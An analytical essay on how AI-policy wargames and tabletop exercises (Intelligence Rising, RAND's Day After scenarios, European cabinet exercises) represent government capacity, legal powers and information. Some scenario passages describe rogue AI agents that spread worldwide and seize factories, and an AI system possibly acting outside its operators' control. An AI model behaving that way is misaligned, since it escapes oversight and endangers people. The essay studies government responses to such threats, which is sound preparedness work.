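Once the American government had used its two actions, it could not restrain a company in its own country, whereas a real president who had spent the year negotiating with China could still call the attorney general. The time pressure is more believable, since leaders do miss things when several crises happen at once. The player also blamed a failure of imagination as well as the rule, and a more confident player might have persuaded the facilitator to allow a third action. Written limits often shape what players think to ask for.

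### Eight actions in eight years

If each turn covers two years and allows two actions, a government averages one policy action a year. CSER says games often span ten to 14 years, which allows ten to 14 actions. An American team would need two and a half turns, or five years, to found an institute for testing AI models, tighten export controls, negotiate with China, fund safety research and respond to a cyberattack. In reality, different US departments could start on all five in the same month.

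The limit applies to the number of actions, however, and does little to restrict their size. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI gave more than 100 tasks to over 50 federal bodies, and a player could describe the whole order in one sentence. In an exercise recounted in TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks*, the American team blocked all chip exports to China within the first hour. The moderator responded by raising the odds that China would invade Taiwan. A real ban would need licensing staff, customs officers and help from other countries that make chips and chipmaking machines. A government can therefore do far more with its two actions if its players think in broad orders than if they think like administrators.

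Companies get the same two actions, but the limit restricts much less of what they normally do. They mostly build and sell AI, which they do through their talent without using policy actions, though they do need actions for lobbying and publicity. Governments mostly make rules, enforce them and negotiate, and nearly all of that has to go through the two actions. State teams also have talent, but a government that relies on its researchers is acting like an AI laboratory.

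The best defence of the rule is that the actions stand for the decisions that reach the president, whose attention is about as scarce as a chief executive's. On that reading, agencies carry on their work in the background, but the facilitator has to describe that work. Otherwise, the Commerce Department would appear to do nothing until a player used an action on it, even over ten years of game time.

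Covering more years does not loosen the limit. *AGI development role-playing game* describes a variant that local effective altruism groups played, with five rounds of three years each. A group may take one private action and up to two public ones per round, which is again one a year at most. The organisers present five to eight new developments each round, so a government could not respond to each one separately. A game that covered fewer years with turns of the same length would allow even fewer actions in total. SXSW London's *Decision-Making at the Edge* (2026) introduced Science 2030, a newer simulation about AI in science from the charity that now runs Intelligence Rising. It covers five years, so a government would take four or five actions if it had two per two-year turn.

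Intelligence Rising also leaves out many of a government's difficulties. In the slides, teams pay nothing to keep a programme going, so an institute founded in the first turn can last until the final one. In the United States, Congress has to fund most agencies every year, so over eight years a hostile majority would have eight chances to cut the institute's budget. Teams can also buy talent directly with budget points, without salary caps, security clearances or unfilled posts. Because teams have few actions but no upkeep, they pursue fewer policies than a real government, and each policy lasts longer and works better than it probably would in practice.

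Which error matters more depends on the question. If a team loses because it never dealt with half of its problems, the action limit probably contributed, and the game probably understates what the state can do. The game probably overstates the state's abilities if the outcome depended on one agency running well for ten years without more money.

### How a defence game budgets for a state

RAND's Hedgemony represents resources in much more detail, but for one department. Jim Mattis, then US secretary of defense, asked for the game to help his team prepare the 2018 National Defense Strategy, according to The Washington Times (2020). RAND's *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020) explains that the American player is the Department of Defense, which has to choose between:

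- posture, meaning where its forces are and how ready they are;
- modernisation, meaning better equipment later;
- force structure, meaning how many units of each kind it keeps.

China, Russia, Iran and North Korea are the rivals, and American allies play as well.

In RAND's *Hedgemony* (2020), players first outline a strategy and then have to carry it out with what they have, including military forces of defined capacity and a pool of resources that refills periodically. One of its designers, a Mr. Spirtas, said in The Washington Times that his yearly budget as a player "will go up and down". This is a simple way to represent Congress, because the department has to plan without knowing next year's budget and no player needs to act as a senator. Intelligence Rising could adopt the same rule with almost no extra time.

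Hedgemony also uses events to test whether players have the resources for their strategy. *A Think Tank Just Created a Board Game That's Like 'Risk'* describes cards that announce a terrorist attack or the death of Kim Jong Un, after which the American player has to decide whether to commit or move forces. Dice determine the outcomes of actions, and players' responses can change their influence points. A unit sent to one crisis is unavailable for another, and forces depend on a line of supply. By contrast, in the online game of Intelligence Rising, China's three points of hard power could reach California without ships, bases or fuel.

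Armed forces are easier to represent this way because defence ministries count their units and know what they cost. Governments have no comparable inventory of their ability to test an AI model or detect a secret data centre, so a designer who wanted the same detail for AI would have to invent most of the numbers. A detailed game can still overstate what a government can do. In Hedgemony, one person can decide between ships now and better aircraft later, while in the US government the armed services and members of Congress fight over that choice for years.

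*Insights from the Development and Play of Tsunami* (2025) describes a RAND game about AGI and relations between states, in which national leaders have to develop AGI and integrate it into their societies while facing economic, military and cultural problems. Intelligence Rising has scores for military force, influence, hacking and money, and represents most domestic trouble through concerns and global stability. Tsunami also covers what a country has to do to adjust when AGI spreads through its economy. A government managing that adjustment has more to do than one that is only racing, so a game about the race alone may understate its burden. But a game at the level of national leaders is still poorly suited to showing which ministry would run out of staff first.

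### Choosing what to ration

A designer can limit government players with points, a number of actions or a supply of staff, or set no limit. Points are flexible because the designer can require more of them for a difficult policy than an easy one and give more to a large state than a small one. In *Rivals* (2025), the referee issues action-point tokens in each of ten turns, which each represent about a year and a half. Points tend to overstate capacity because a government can use them for anything, while real money and people are harder to move. Designers can reduce this error by tying points to departments, so that defence points can't be used to hire export inspectors.

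Action limits tend to understate how many things a state can do at once, as the count above shows. Designers can give each member of a government team their own action, so that a president, a commerce secretary and a diplomat can work in parallel. They can also let a policy continue in later turns without using a new action, but require the team to spend resources to maintain it. Giving states more actions than companies would also help, though company players would then have less to do, which matters in a teaching game.

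Staff may be the best thing to ration in an AI exercise, because governments compete with AI companies for the same few experts. Suppose the American team has eight units of skilled staff. Enforcing export controls takes three units for as long as the controls last, testing new models takes three, and verifying a treaty takes four. The team can run any two of these at once, but if it can hire only one unit per turn, it has to wait two turns to run all three. Because players would be rationing a specific resource, an organiser could report which shortage stopped them. This design tends to understate what a government can do in an emergency, when it can borrow people from the armed forces, national laboratories and contractors. A rule that lets the team borrow staff for a single turn, while setting back other work, would partly correct this.

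RAND's Day After AGI exercises, which had reached 52 sessions of nine scenarios when Girven described them, do not limit players' resources or number of actions, and none of the courses of action has a price. This suits a two-hour discussion, but it tends to overstate what a government can do, because a group can recommend six large programmes that would all need the same 50 specialists. Experienced players sometimes point this out. Organisers could make sure the problem comes up by asking the group, in the last ten minutes, to keep only three recommendations and name the office that would carry out each one.

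A designer can test how much an action limit matters by running the same scenario twice, first with two government actions per turn and then with six. If the government still acts too late with six, the limit is unlikely to be the main reason.

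## Deciding what the government may order

A budget and a fixed number of actions limit how much a government player can attempt. Designers must also decide which orders the player may give and whether anyone else must agree to them. Intelligence Rising lets players write their own orders, while RAND's players discuss a list the designers prepared.

### Open orders and prepared lists

Rulings on open orders depend on what the facilitator knows. Gruetzemacher and colleagues admit that it can be hard to rule in real time on moves that involve AI research, business strategy and relations between great powers. The three facilitators behind their review hold doctorates in the history and philosophy of science, computer science, and management information systems. When a player orders a company to stop training a model, one of them has to decide within a minute or so whether American law allows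 it.

With a prepared list, the designer can work out what the government may order before the session and ask a lawyer. Every group also receives the same options, which makes runs easier to compare. But players tend to assume that someone has cleared any option on a staff paper, because in a real council the government's lawyers usually would have. If the designer writes "suspend all large training runs for 90 days", the players will debate whether this is wise and may never ask whether the president can order it, even though no statute clearly grants that power.

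In RAND's Two Moonshots scenario, the president has more legal authority to carry out some of the players' recommendations than others. Players learn that China has decided on a $200 billion programme to reach AGI within 12 months, and then that an American company claims to have reached it and wants government support. Predd and colleagues report that participants often recommended capital investment and looser energy regulation, and saw opportunities to give AI companies classified data. The president controls most classified information and could share it with cleared staff without anyone else's approval. But large investments need money from Congress, and the states regulate much of the electricity system, including most decisions about where to build power plants.

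Participants who believed that the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would have bypassed the government's traditional processes. Some of those processes are customs that a president can drop, such as circulating a draft among departments, but the law requires others, such as the public comment period for most new regulations. An exercise that lets players skip both kinds overstates what the government may legally do.

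A list can also omit powers the government has. Players in Two Moonshots needed to judge whether the company's claim was true. The Defense Production Act lets the president put defence orders first, but it also lets the government demand information from companies. President Biden's 2023 order on AI used that power to make developers report on their largest training runs. If the staff paper leaves the power out and nobody at the table has heard of it, the government looks more dependent on the company's goodwill than it is.

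A designer could mark each option as one the president can order now, one whose legality lawyers dispute, or one that would require Congress to act. Readers of the after-action report could then see which recommendations need legislation. Smith and colleagues do not print the courses of action that the staff presented in Robot Insurgency, so readers cannot tell which ideas came from the players and which from the designers.

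### RAND's Day After format

RAND researchers developed the Day After method in the 1990s for exercises on nuclear proliferation. The AI version keeps that method's two turns and needs no preparation from the players, so RAND can run it often and with very different groups. Girven counts more than 1,400 player hours over 52 sessions, or about 13 players per two-hour session. RAND schedules a session only when it is confident of getting at least ten players with a mix of professional backgrounds.

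The facilitator plays the National Security Advisor and convenes the Principals Committee. In the first turn, a subject-matter expert briefs the players on intelligence reports and public information about the crisis, and they can ask clarifying questions. The facilitator then leads a discussion of objectives, options and the likely consequences of each. The second turn repeats this with a new briefing, in which the crisis has usually worsened, though sometimes it has just gone in an unexpected direction. At the end, the facilitator asks the players what they now think of their first response. Some groups also work backwards from the crisis to what the government could have done beforehand, which RAND calls backcasting.

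RAND asks players for light role-play. They represent the interests and responsibilities of their post but are not bound by them, and they don't have to imitate anyone who has held it. A player acting as treasury secretary can therefore support a plan that the real Treasury would oppose for months. This keeps a two-hour meeting from becoming a quarrel between departments, but it probably makes the government look more united than it is.

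The players finish by recommending a course of action to the president, and nobody tests whether it would work. RAND writes the scenario for both turns in advance, so if the players in Robot Insurgency recommend a nationwide shutdown in the first turn, the AI agents will still have spread around the world by the second. The format is good at showing what experienced people would want to do, but it provides no evidence that they could do it.

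Legal objections arise only if a player thinks of them. RAND could prompt them with almost no extra effort by having the facilitator ask under what authority the president would act on each recommendation.

### The Robot Insurgency runs

RAND ran this scenario four times over two months, starting in spring 2025. Of the 50 participants, 17 were current or former government officials, and 11 of them made up the entire fourth group. The third group had one official and 11 analysts, nine of them junior. The report combines the results of all four groups, so a remark about what the government can't do may come from a former deputy secretary or a junior analyst.

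The players discuss the cyberattack in the first turn without knowing who is responsible. By the time they learn that AI agents carried it out, the agents have begun taking over factories. The agents' motives are unknown, and they do not communicate.

The players' preferred orders in the first turn depended on whom they suspected. If China was responsible, they considered the attack an act of war and wanted an assertive response that would forestall Chinese moves elsewhere, for example in the Taiwan Strait. Against terrorists, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. Against a rogue AI, they wanted to work with China quickly to lock down networks. They regarded these responses as mutually exclusive, since the United States could hardly mobilise against China while asking it for deep cooperation.

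Participants therefore looked for "no-regret" orders that would make sense whoever was responsible. They proposed strengthening the cyberdefences of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres that might be compromised, and planning how to neutralise dangerous robots, drones and vehicles. In the second turn, every group wanted to attack the agents but was unsure how. Suggestions ranged from cutting off a single infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which disable electronics over a wide area. Some participants thought the government might encourage civilians to destroy potentially dangerous machines, but others objected that this could wreck systems needed to end the crisis.

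Several of these orders have a legal basis that the report does not discuss. The Communications Act of 1934 lets the president close facilities for wire communication after proclaiming a state or threat of war, although it is unsettled whether a data centre counts as such a facility or whether a rogue program counts as such a threat. The Federal Aviation Administration, which closed American airspace on 11 September 2001, can ban civilian drone flights. The federal cybersecurity agency, however, can issue binding directives to civilian federal agencies but can mostly only advise private companies.

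A council with officials from the transport, justice and homeland security departments might have mentioned all this. Smith and colleagues say they invited people from the departments of war (the Defense Department's new name), state, treasury and commerce and from the intelligence agencies. They do not list transport, justice or homeland security.

The capabilities that participants said they lacked were:

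- a way to shut down particular machines, together with the companies that build and run them;
- the expertise to analyse an AI model quickly, trace its origin, and tell an accident from an attack;
- options for deterring other states from exploiting the crisis;
- weapons or methods for striking back at the agents;
- communications that the agents could not have compromised;
- backups for systems such as finance, food and health care;
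- a private channel to China about rogue AI.

Participants also wanted five playbooks, or ready-made plans, including one for talking to the public and one for continuing AI research during a cyberattack. Some thought that manufacturers would have to build shutdown switches physically into machines, since compromised software might not carry out a shutdown order. In two sessions that included backcasting, participants worried about how such switches would affect security and civil rights.

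None of these capabilities or playbooks is a legal power, although the fifth playbook, on rules of engagement for novel threats, comes close. This is more likely because the format calls for capabilities and never tests an order than because the president already has enough authority for a crisis of this kind. Players' discussions did raise the question of powers in a different scenario, and RAND's Societal Warfare report recommends clarifying which authorities apply to foreign influence campaigns that mix disinformation, hacking and physical attack.

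Smith and colleagues suggest giving future groups the ability to trace the attack quickly, or a scenario in which the government has already invested in protecting infrastructure. These changes would make the exercise much more like an experiment. RAND could vary the law in the same way, by telling one group that a statute lets the president order private machines offline and another that no such statute exists. If neither group could stop the agents, a new emergency law would be a poor first step.

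### What the players of Viral Uplift thought they could contain

The Viral Uplift scenario concerns a different kind of order, one restricting access to an AI model. Somebody accidentally releases a virus that an AI model helped create, causing a pandemic, while several states and other groups race to acquire similar weapons. Shenk and colleagues report on ten sessions with 119 participants.

The players disagreed about whether AI had fundamentally changed biological threats or only made existing ones worse, and about whether the government should restrict AI models or go after the people likely to misuse them. They also weighed security against scientific and commercial progress. They ranked better biological surveillance and early warning highest among capabilities, and also wanted more intelligence and counterintelligence and monitoring of how dangerous capabilities spread.

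These priorities suggest that participants had more confidence in detecting and surviving an outbreak than in keeping the capability out of the wrong hands. The website ThinkTankWeekly goes further in its summary of the report by Shenk and colleagues. It says the exercises revealed that containing advanced AI capabilities is probably infeasible, and that participants preferred to build resilience through medical countermeasures, partnerships with companies and threat detection, though they still saw a need to restrict access and target malicious actors. RAND's own summary does not include this conclusion about containment, so it is safer to treat it as a plausible reading than as a finding. In the scenario, the virus was already loose and several groups were close behind, so restricting one model would have come too late.

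An order to restrict a model works only if someone can obey it. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with an exercise that used the Day After method. In Germany, the Netherlands and France, 15 to 20 senior officials per country played cabinet members. In the scenario, criminals were exploiting FlowGPT, a fictional model whose developer had received public money and backing. The cabinet had some leverage over the developer, but using it meant admitting a failure and acting against a strategic asset.

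In the second turn, a competing model appeared with the same capabilities, few safeguards and open weights, so anyone could download and run it. The cabinet lost its leverage because a government cannot recall a file that thousands of people have copied. A report on the first turn alone would suggest that these governments were reluctant to act, but including the second turn makes them look powerless, although their legal powers did not change.

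Participants also proposed using public funding and procurement to obtain more information from developers. This kind of power is easy to miss in an exercise built around emergency orders. A government that pays for a model can write inspection rights into the contract without a new law, but it has to include them before signing.

### How Intelligence Rising handles nationalisation

A facilitator can add two checks to an American nationalisation order. The check for opposition in Congress tests the country's internal stability, and the legal challenge is a contest of soft power between the government and the company. The facilitator's choice of checks can matter more than anything the player does. If the checks are independent and each has a 60% chance of success, requiring both instead of one lowers a team's chance of success from 60% to 36%.

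The soft-power contest represents a courtroom poorly. The side with more soft power is more likely to win, but a court first asks whether the law allows the order. In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman seized the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. The Supreme Court ruled against him 6–3 in June because neither the Constitution nor any act of Congress gave him that power. A facilitator could model this better by asking the player to name a statute and setting the odds based on the answer. A player with no statute could still seize the company and run it for some weeks, which may be long enough to matter in a game about fast-moving AI.

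The contest also puts an American government at a disadvantage because players usually try nationalisation towards the end of the game, after the companies have spent several turns accumulating influence and money. The companies would be weaker opponents in the first turn, so a report that the American state "could not" nationalise them may reflect how long the players waited.

The facilitators treat complete nationalisation as acceptable in China but unacceptable in the West, and they consider this an advantage for China. In one example from the games, China nationalises Baidu, and the gain in cyber power gives it a decisive lead. Players representing the Chinese government and the Chinese company often plan their actions together at one table without being told to.

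There is evidence that Beijing can command its technology companies. In November 2020, regulators stopped the Chinese payments company Ant Group from listing its shares two days before trading was due to begin. But stopping a listing takes much less capacity than running a laboratory. Tencent's largest shareholder is Dutch, and Tencent's researchers could leave for other employers if the state took over. A game in which China's takeover order succeeds without friction probably represents the government's authority fairly well but overstates how much it would gain. The designers could add a dice roll for the loss of researchers after any nationalisation, in either country.

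American governments in the game more often partner with companies, for example by taking a majority stake in Microsoft's AI division. The company then typically keeps the final decision on deploying the most advanced AI, while the state provides military protection. Gruetzemacher and colleagues sometimes count these partnerships as nationalisation and sometimes treat them as separate. The distinction matters because a government that owns a company can stop a deployment, but one that only partners with it may not be able to.

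### Why players rarely used the Defense Production Act

Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that these partnerships very rarely involved the Defense Production Act, which they say effectively lets federal agencies nationalise companies or take control of their operations. They suggest that companies avoid such drastic action because of the soft power and economic power they have gained by the later stages of the game.

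That explanation fits the way the game works. Companies grow stronger each turn, and the American government often has to offer them favourable regulation in return for cooperation, so a player who expects to lose a contest with them has good reason not to start one. However, the facilitators overestimate what the Act allows. The original 1950 version let the government requisition property, but Congress let that part lapse in 1953. The president can still allocate materials and facilities, support production with loans and purchases, and require companies to accept defence contracts and fulfil them first. This priority power expressly excludes employment contracts, so the president cannot use it to make an engineer stay at work.

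There are also simpler explanations. Many players may never have heard of the Act, since 21 of the 43 games took place in the United Kingdom, seven in the United States and eight entirely online. Those who had heard of it would have had to use one of two policy actions on it. The frequency itself is uncertain, because the facilitators filled in documentation forms for only 17 games and relied more heavily on memory for the rest. The evidence doesn't show whether players considered the Act and feared the company's response or never thought of it.

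*Soft Nationalization*, a post on the forum LessWrong, offers another reason to expect few dramatic takeovers. It argues that the government will take control of frontier AI gradually, as national security concerns grow, and that a new Manhattan Project is unrealistic for an industry with more than $1 trillion in private funding and tens of thousands of participants. This is a forecast and not evidence about the games. If it is right, the partnerships in Intelligence Rising are the realistic result, and the absence of the Act would show little about whether companies had become too strong for the state.

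If a player in a future game did invoke the Act to take over a company, a facilitator who shared the earlier facilitators' reading of it might well approve the takeover, giving the government a power that Congress withdrew more than 70 years ago.

### Three common orders and the law behind them

Players often want to halt a training run, take over a company or cut off a rival's chips. The laws governing these actions differ so much that a designer who treats all three as "emergency powers" will get at least one wrong.

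No federal statute expressly lets the president stop an American company from training a model. A player could cite the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977, which lets the president block transactions during a national emergency. However, the threat must come substantially from abroad, and the transaction must involve property in which a foreign country or person has an interest. That might cover dealings with a Chinese customer or a Gulf investor, but it fits a wholly domestic training run poorly. Under the Defense Production Act, the government could displace the run by demanding the data centre's capacity for defence work. It is unclear whether courts would accept this, particularly because the Supreme Court expects clear permission from Congress for decisions of great economic and political importance.

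A player representing the European Commission has more specific powers. Under the EU's AI Act of 2024, the Commission can ask the provider of a general-purpose model to reduce a serious systemic risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model, and it can fine a provider that refuses. These powers mainly concern models on the European market, and the Act exempts research and development before a model reaches the market. It is therefore doubtful that the Commission could stop a training run in progress or act against a model that a company uses only internally. A European player who orders a halt to an unreleased system probably overstates the Commission's power.

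Under the steel ruling, an American player needs a statute to take over a company. One candidate that few players will know is section 18 of the Military Selective Service Act, the draft law of 1948. It lets the president seize and operate a company's plant if the company refuses a compulsory order for articles or materials that Congress has authorised for the armed forces. Nobody knows whether a trained model counts as an article or a material, or whether a company that offered the army some other version of its model would count as refusing. The Fifth Amendment would also require the government to compensate the owners, and only Congress could provide that much money.

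The EU cannot nationalise a company itself, because its treaties leave the system of property ownership to the member states. A player who orders a takeover for "Europe" therefore needs a national parliament to pass a law. A German player could cite Article 15 of the German constitution, which allows parliament to transfer means of production to public ownership if it also sets the compensation. No German government has ever used it, so there is no ruling on whether an AI model would qualify. European rules on state aid and the free movement of capital could still complicate a takeover.

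**Cutting off chips** is the order for which an American player has the strongest legal authority. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department require licences for exports of advanced chips and refuse to grant them. Its rules also cover some chips made abroad with American technology. Remote access is harder to restrict, because a Chinese company can rent time on chips in a Malaysian data centre without any chip entering China. The Commerce Department advised in 2009 that providing computing capacity is not in itself an export, and members of Congress have since proposed bills to control remote access. The Act also does not cover an American company's purchase of chips for a data centre in Texas. To stop that purchase, a player would have to rely on the Defense Production Act's power to allocate scarce materials, which is a less certain authority.

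A 2021 EU regulation sets common rules for exporting goods with both civilian and military uses, but national authorities issue the licences. The Dutch government, for example, decides whether the chipmaking equipment company ASML may ship a machine. The European Chips Act of 2023 adds a power that resembles the American one over defence contracts. Once the EU's member governments activate the act's crisis stage, the Commission can require certain chip factories to put orders for critical sectors first. That would let a European player steer supplies from those factories, but most of the advanced AI chips European companies use come from Taiwan, where the Commission has no such power.

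## Deciding what the government knows

A government can use its powers only on things it knows about. Customs officers can't stop a shipment of chips that nobody has reported to them, and a president can't halt a training run that the company has kept secret. So designers have to decide what government players know at each point in the exercise, how sure they can be of it, and who tells them.

Exercise designers can control what government players know in several ways. Teams can make moves that only the facilitator sees. A briefing can omit a central fact, such as who carried out an attack. Players from two agencies can receive reports that contradict each other. A company team can hold the facts and pass on only what suits it. In the most open exercises, everyone sits at one table and hears everything. A company player who wants to hide a project from the president then has to leave the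 room or slip the facilitator a note, which may not occur to a first-time player.

### Secret moves in Intelligence Rising

In Intelligence Rising, a team can hide its research or one of its policy actions from the other teams, and the facilitator resolves the hidden move privately. Gruetzemacher and colleagues give the example of Microsoft signing a treaty not to advance AI further until the safety research is complete, then continuing in secret.

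A government that wants to discover such a project usually has to spy. In one example, the US government and Microsoft hack a secret Tencent project that is building the most advanced AI in the game. In another, the Chinese government bribes Chinese nationals who work for Western AI companies. The theft of model weights or research secrets was one of the most common events across all the games, and it often surprised its victims near the end, when it could undo everything they had achieved.

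An espionage operation uses one of the team's two policy actions, so a government that also wants to pass a law and sign a treaty may know very little about its rivals. Real intelligence agencies watch foreign laboratories all year without a new order from the president. Unless the facilitator volunteers some of what those agencies would find, the game understates what a large state knows. A designer could give each state a roll every turn for every secret foreign project, without using an action. With a 30% chance of discovery per turn, the state would have about a 66% chance of finding a given project within three turns, or six years of game time.

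The game probably understates even more what governments know about companies at home. The facilitators saw American companies act without their government's knowledge much more often than Chinese ones, and players rarely made audits of AI companies a priority. But a team of two or three people can easily keep a secret for an afternoon, while a real AI company has thousands of employees who might leak it.

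Secrecy also affects treaties. In the few games where teams agreed to slow down or to build the most advanced AI jointly, the facilitator could ask each party in secret whether it was complying or cheating. The facilitator first told them how easy cheating would be, based on how much effort the parties had put into verification. Usually at least one team with a lot of research capacity cheated. The rule gives players a reason to work on verification early, as it should, but nobody knows how reliably inspectors could detect a hidden training run, so the facilitator has to guess the odds. The players also knew that the game was about to end and that they would never have to deal with the other side again, which may have made them more willing to cheat.

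The facilitators conclude that states and the public will always be catching up with the effects of the last generation of AI unless governments regulate the pace of progress or invest in anticipating it. They compare this to cars, which by their account took roughly a century of regulation before deaths began to level off, and to social media, which went unregulated for more than a decade. In the game, some government players were still working on misinformation and data rules while companies were trying to automate a large share of jobs.

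Gruetzemacher and colleagues also say that they designed the game so that, unless governments regulate early or invest in foresight, companies race ahead and produce "concerns" that states then have to deal with. The lag is therefore partly a premise, but the players also seldom took these steps. They may have failed to look ahead because they had only two actions, or because they couldn't imagine which harms were coming. A facilitator could distinguish between these explanations by showing the government team the next turn's concerns one turn early. If the team still ignored them, more information would not have helped much.

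### Two Moonshots and the claim that nobody could check

RAND's Two Moonshots scenario gives its players very good information about China but much poorer information about an American company. In the first turn, they learn that China has decided to pursue AGI, with a $200 billion budget and a 12-month deadline. Few real cabinets could count on learning all of this at once. Even outside estimates of China's annual military spending, which analysts have studied for decades, differ by hundreds of billions of dollars.

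The players cannot tell from the intelligence whether the plan can succeed. They face a similar question in the second turn, when the American company claims to have reached AGI and asks for support. RAND reports that participants in the six runs had to judge both the Chinese timetable and the company's claim for themselves. Participants emphasised that the United States needed to build the government capacity to understand frontier AI developments at home and abroad.

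A company's claim to have reached AGI is weak evidence because the company gains if the government believes it. Suppose officials initially think there is a 10% chance that the company has reached AGI. The company would make the claim 90% of the time if it had, and 30% of the time if it hadn't, because it wants the support. After hearing the claim, officials should raise their estimate to 25%. If government testers who are right 90% of the time then confirm the claim, the estimate rises to 75%. These figures are only illustrative, but they suggest how much a government loses without its own testers.

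Besides disagreeing about the claim, the participants differed on how long the government had to respond, depending on how each of them defined AGI. Those who worried more about falling behind China than about threats to humanity wanted to counter China's progress or speed up America's. Those who emphasised safety were willing to give up some of the American lead to reach an understanding with China.

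Better information would have narrowed these disagreements without ending them, because measuring what a model does doesn't settle how much risk to accept. The participants also wanted a quick way to assess whether the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage. No test of the model could answer that, because it depends on how fast rivals catch up and what they steal. An exercise in which officials ask for more analysis can therefore make it look as if the government only lacks information, when it is also divided over what it wants.

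RAND published its report on these runs in October 2025, and what the US government can learn about AI models has changed since. According to *Britain Sets AI Safety Standards*, an article from the Center for European Policy Analysis, the United States tests models through the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and, since June 2026, through a classified benchmarking process. A rerun of the scenario that left out the testers would now understate what the government can find out. RAND could instead give players a preliminary test result in the second turn, or explain why the testers had not yet seen the model.

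### Cyber Surprise and the attack without a culprit

In Cyber Surprise, the government begins with good access to a rival's networks and then loses it. *Wargaming an AGI cyber surprise*, an account of RAND's report in the newsletter Faster, Please!, describes six sessions held in 2025 with RAND analysts, outside experts and, in some cases, former senior national security officials. In the scenario, American intelligence learns that China has built an AI system called LING MAO that can analyse, write and repair software on its own. China uses the system to patch weaknesses in its networks at unprecedented speed, and the United States starts to lose its long-standing access to them.

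Over the following week, cyberattacks hit American manufacturing, banking and telecommunications. Taiwan suffers severe disruption just before a typhoon that threatens its chip production. The evidence points towards Beijing but is inconclusive. The Chinese state could have launched the attacks, the AI could be acting outside its operators' control, or someone else could be exploiting the confusion.

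The players had no reliable intelligence about what LING MAO could do or how far comparable American models had advanced. Yet many argued for aggressive measures, such as sabotaging the Chinese system or exploiting the remaining access before it vanished. Some suggested an intelligence operation to acquire the model. Several thought they had to act now or lose the chance, because they feared a lasting shift in the balance of power.

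The players' lack of information seems to have made them readier to act. The same thing happened in Robot Insurgency, where the players did not know whether more attacks were coming. RAND reports that this uncertainty swayed them towards more aggressive responses and preventive action, even if that action was disruptive. In both scenarios, the government had the means to do something drastic but lacked the knowledge to target it well. An exercise that reports only how forcefully the players responded would make such a government look strong.

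Neither set of sessions had a comparison group that knew who was responsible, so these players might have escalated anyway. Cyber Surprise also gives players a reason to hurry, because the access is disappearing regardless of who launched the attacks. A version with stable access would show whether players were reacting to the uncertainty or to the deadline.

Researchers at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, came closer to testing attribution. Their study, republished by the Republic of Agora (2025), describes mock Principals Committee meetings in which senior experts from government, industry, universities and think tanks responded to a massive cyberattack by Russia, China or Iran. The researchers gave each scenario a different level of certainty about the attacker, but the number of deaths and the international context also differed. In one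 scenario, few people died, the attacker was a near-peer competitor, and confidence in the attribution was very low. If players hold back in that scenario, they may be reacting to the small death toll or the adversary's strength rather than to the weak evidence. To isolate the effect of attribution, the researchers would have to run one scenario several times and change only the confidence level.

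### The European exercises and the developer's account

In the three European exercises, the state-backed developer of FlowGPT, a model that criminals are exploiting, has the missing information. RAND Europe ran the exercises with the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, and Mila, an AI research institute in Quebec. They based the scenario on the 2026 International AI Safety Report, an expert review of the evidence on AI risks.

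Shamir and colleagues report that the German, Dutch and French cabinets had no trustworthy way to assess the model independently and had to rely on risk assessments that the developer chose to provide. The developer had a reason to play down the danger, since a bad assessment might lead the government to restrict its product. The ministers who had promoted the company also had a reason to believe it. Dependence on the developer therefore left the government with poor information and little desire to seek better information.

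Some of the gaps the cabinets faced were unrelated to the developer. Participants spent time debating whether they faced a national crisis or a routine operational problem, because nobody had agreed beforehand on what would count as a crisis. National agencies had no baseline assessment of how exposed their critical infrastructure and government systems were to AI-enabled attacks, so the players could not decide what to protect first. A minister could not have learned from FlowGPT's internal test results which hospitals ran vulnerable software. Participants wanted systematic reviews of cyberdefence to identify such weaknesses, as well as technical staff to evaluate models.

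When the open-weight rival appeared in the second turn, the cabinets lost their leverage, and the information available to them also changed. A government with skilled testers can measure what an open-weight model does without the company's permission. But criminals can run the model on their own machines, where no company records who is using it or for what. A state with good testers would know more about the second model's capabilities than about FlowGPT's, but less about its misuse. A state without testers would know little about either.

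In a white paper on AI and cyberattacks, the Paris Peace Forum (2026), a French organisation that works on international cooperation, describes the lack of evidence on actual misuse as the most consequential gap in governance. Most recent effort has instead gone into testing what models can do before release, and each group involved sees only part of the chain that leads from an AI model to an attack. The white paper recommends assuming that attackers use AI, and asking how much capability it adds and what effects it has. A designer who follows this advice would tell the cabinet at the start that the criminals used AI, and leave it unclear whether they could have done the same damage without it.

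The cabinets' ignorance is more realistic for some countries than for others. CEPA's *Europe Should Blame Itself for Its Mythos Exclusion* contrasts the UK, whose institute evaluates models and has secure testing processes, with the rest of Europe, which has legal authority but no body that companies and security agencies trust to test sensitive models. Several European countries do have AI institutes, including France, a founding member of the international network of such institutes in 2024, and Germany, which has since set one up. But an institute can tell a minister little about an unreleased model until the developer gives it access. The exercises' assumption that cabinets know little is therefore fairly plausible for Germany or France, but it would understate what a British cabinet could learn.

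The participants' call for independent technical capacity deserves some caution, because the scenario removed that capacity and one of the organisers supplies it. Their request for an infrastructure review is stronger evidence, because it drew on these senior officials' knowledge of their own agencies.

### When a briefing tells players too much

The expert briefings in RAND's exercises usually tell players more than a real cabinet would know in the first hours of a crisis. The expert may leave out the culprit, but the facts given are generally true and consistent. In Robot Insurgency, for example, players learn that 26 people have died in Los Angeles. Officials making decisions in the first week of a real disaster often work with figures that are wrong by a factor of two, without knowing whether they are too high or too low. Even in late September 2001, New York's official count of the dead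 and missing at the World Trade Center was above 6,000, and the final toll there was 2,753.

Even excellent intelligence can contain large errors. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, American aircraft photographed the launch sites in detail, but analysts estimated that there were around 10,000 Soviet troops on the island when there were more than 40,000. They also never confirmed that nuclear warheads had arrived. President Kennedy's advisers discussed an invasion based on this incomplete picture. An AI exercise could reproduce this by including one or two reports that later turn out to be false, and telling players beforehand that some reports will be wrong.

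RAND's single briefing also gives all the players the same information. In a real Principals Committee, the intelligence agencies may have a source they will not describe to the Treasury, and the commerce secretary may have heard something from a chief executive that morning. Members have to decide what to share, and someone may leave out an important fact. A designer can represent this by giving each player a card with different information. Some players will forget to mention what is on their card, as officials sometimes do, and the cards add about ten minutes to the session.

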